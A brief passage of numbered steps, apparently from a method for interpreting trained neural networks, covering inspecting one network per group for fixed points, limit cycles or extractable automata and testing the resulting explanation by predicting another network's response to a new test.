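4. Inspect one network from each group. Look for fixed points and limit cycles, or extract an automaton if the task has discrete states.
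5. Use the explanation to predict how another network in the group will respond to a new test. If the prediction fails, divide the group or revise the explanation.
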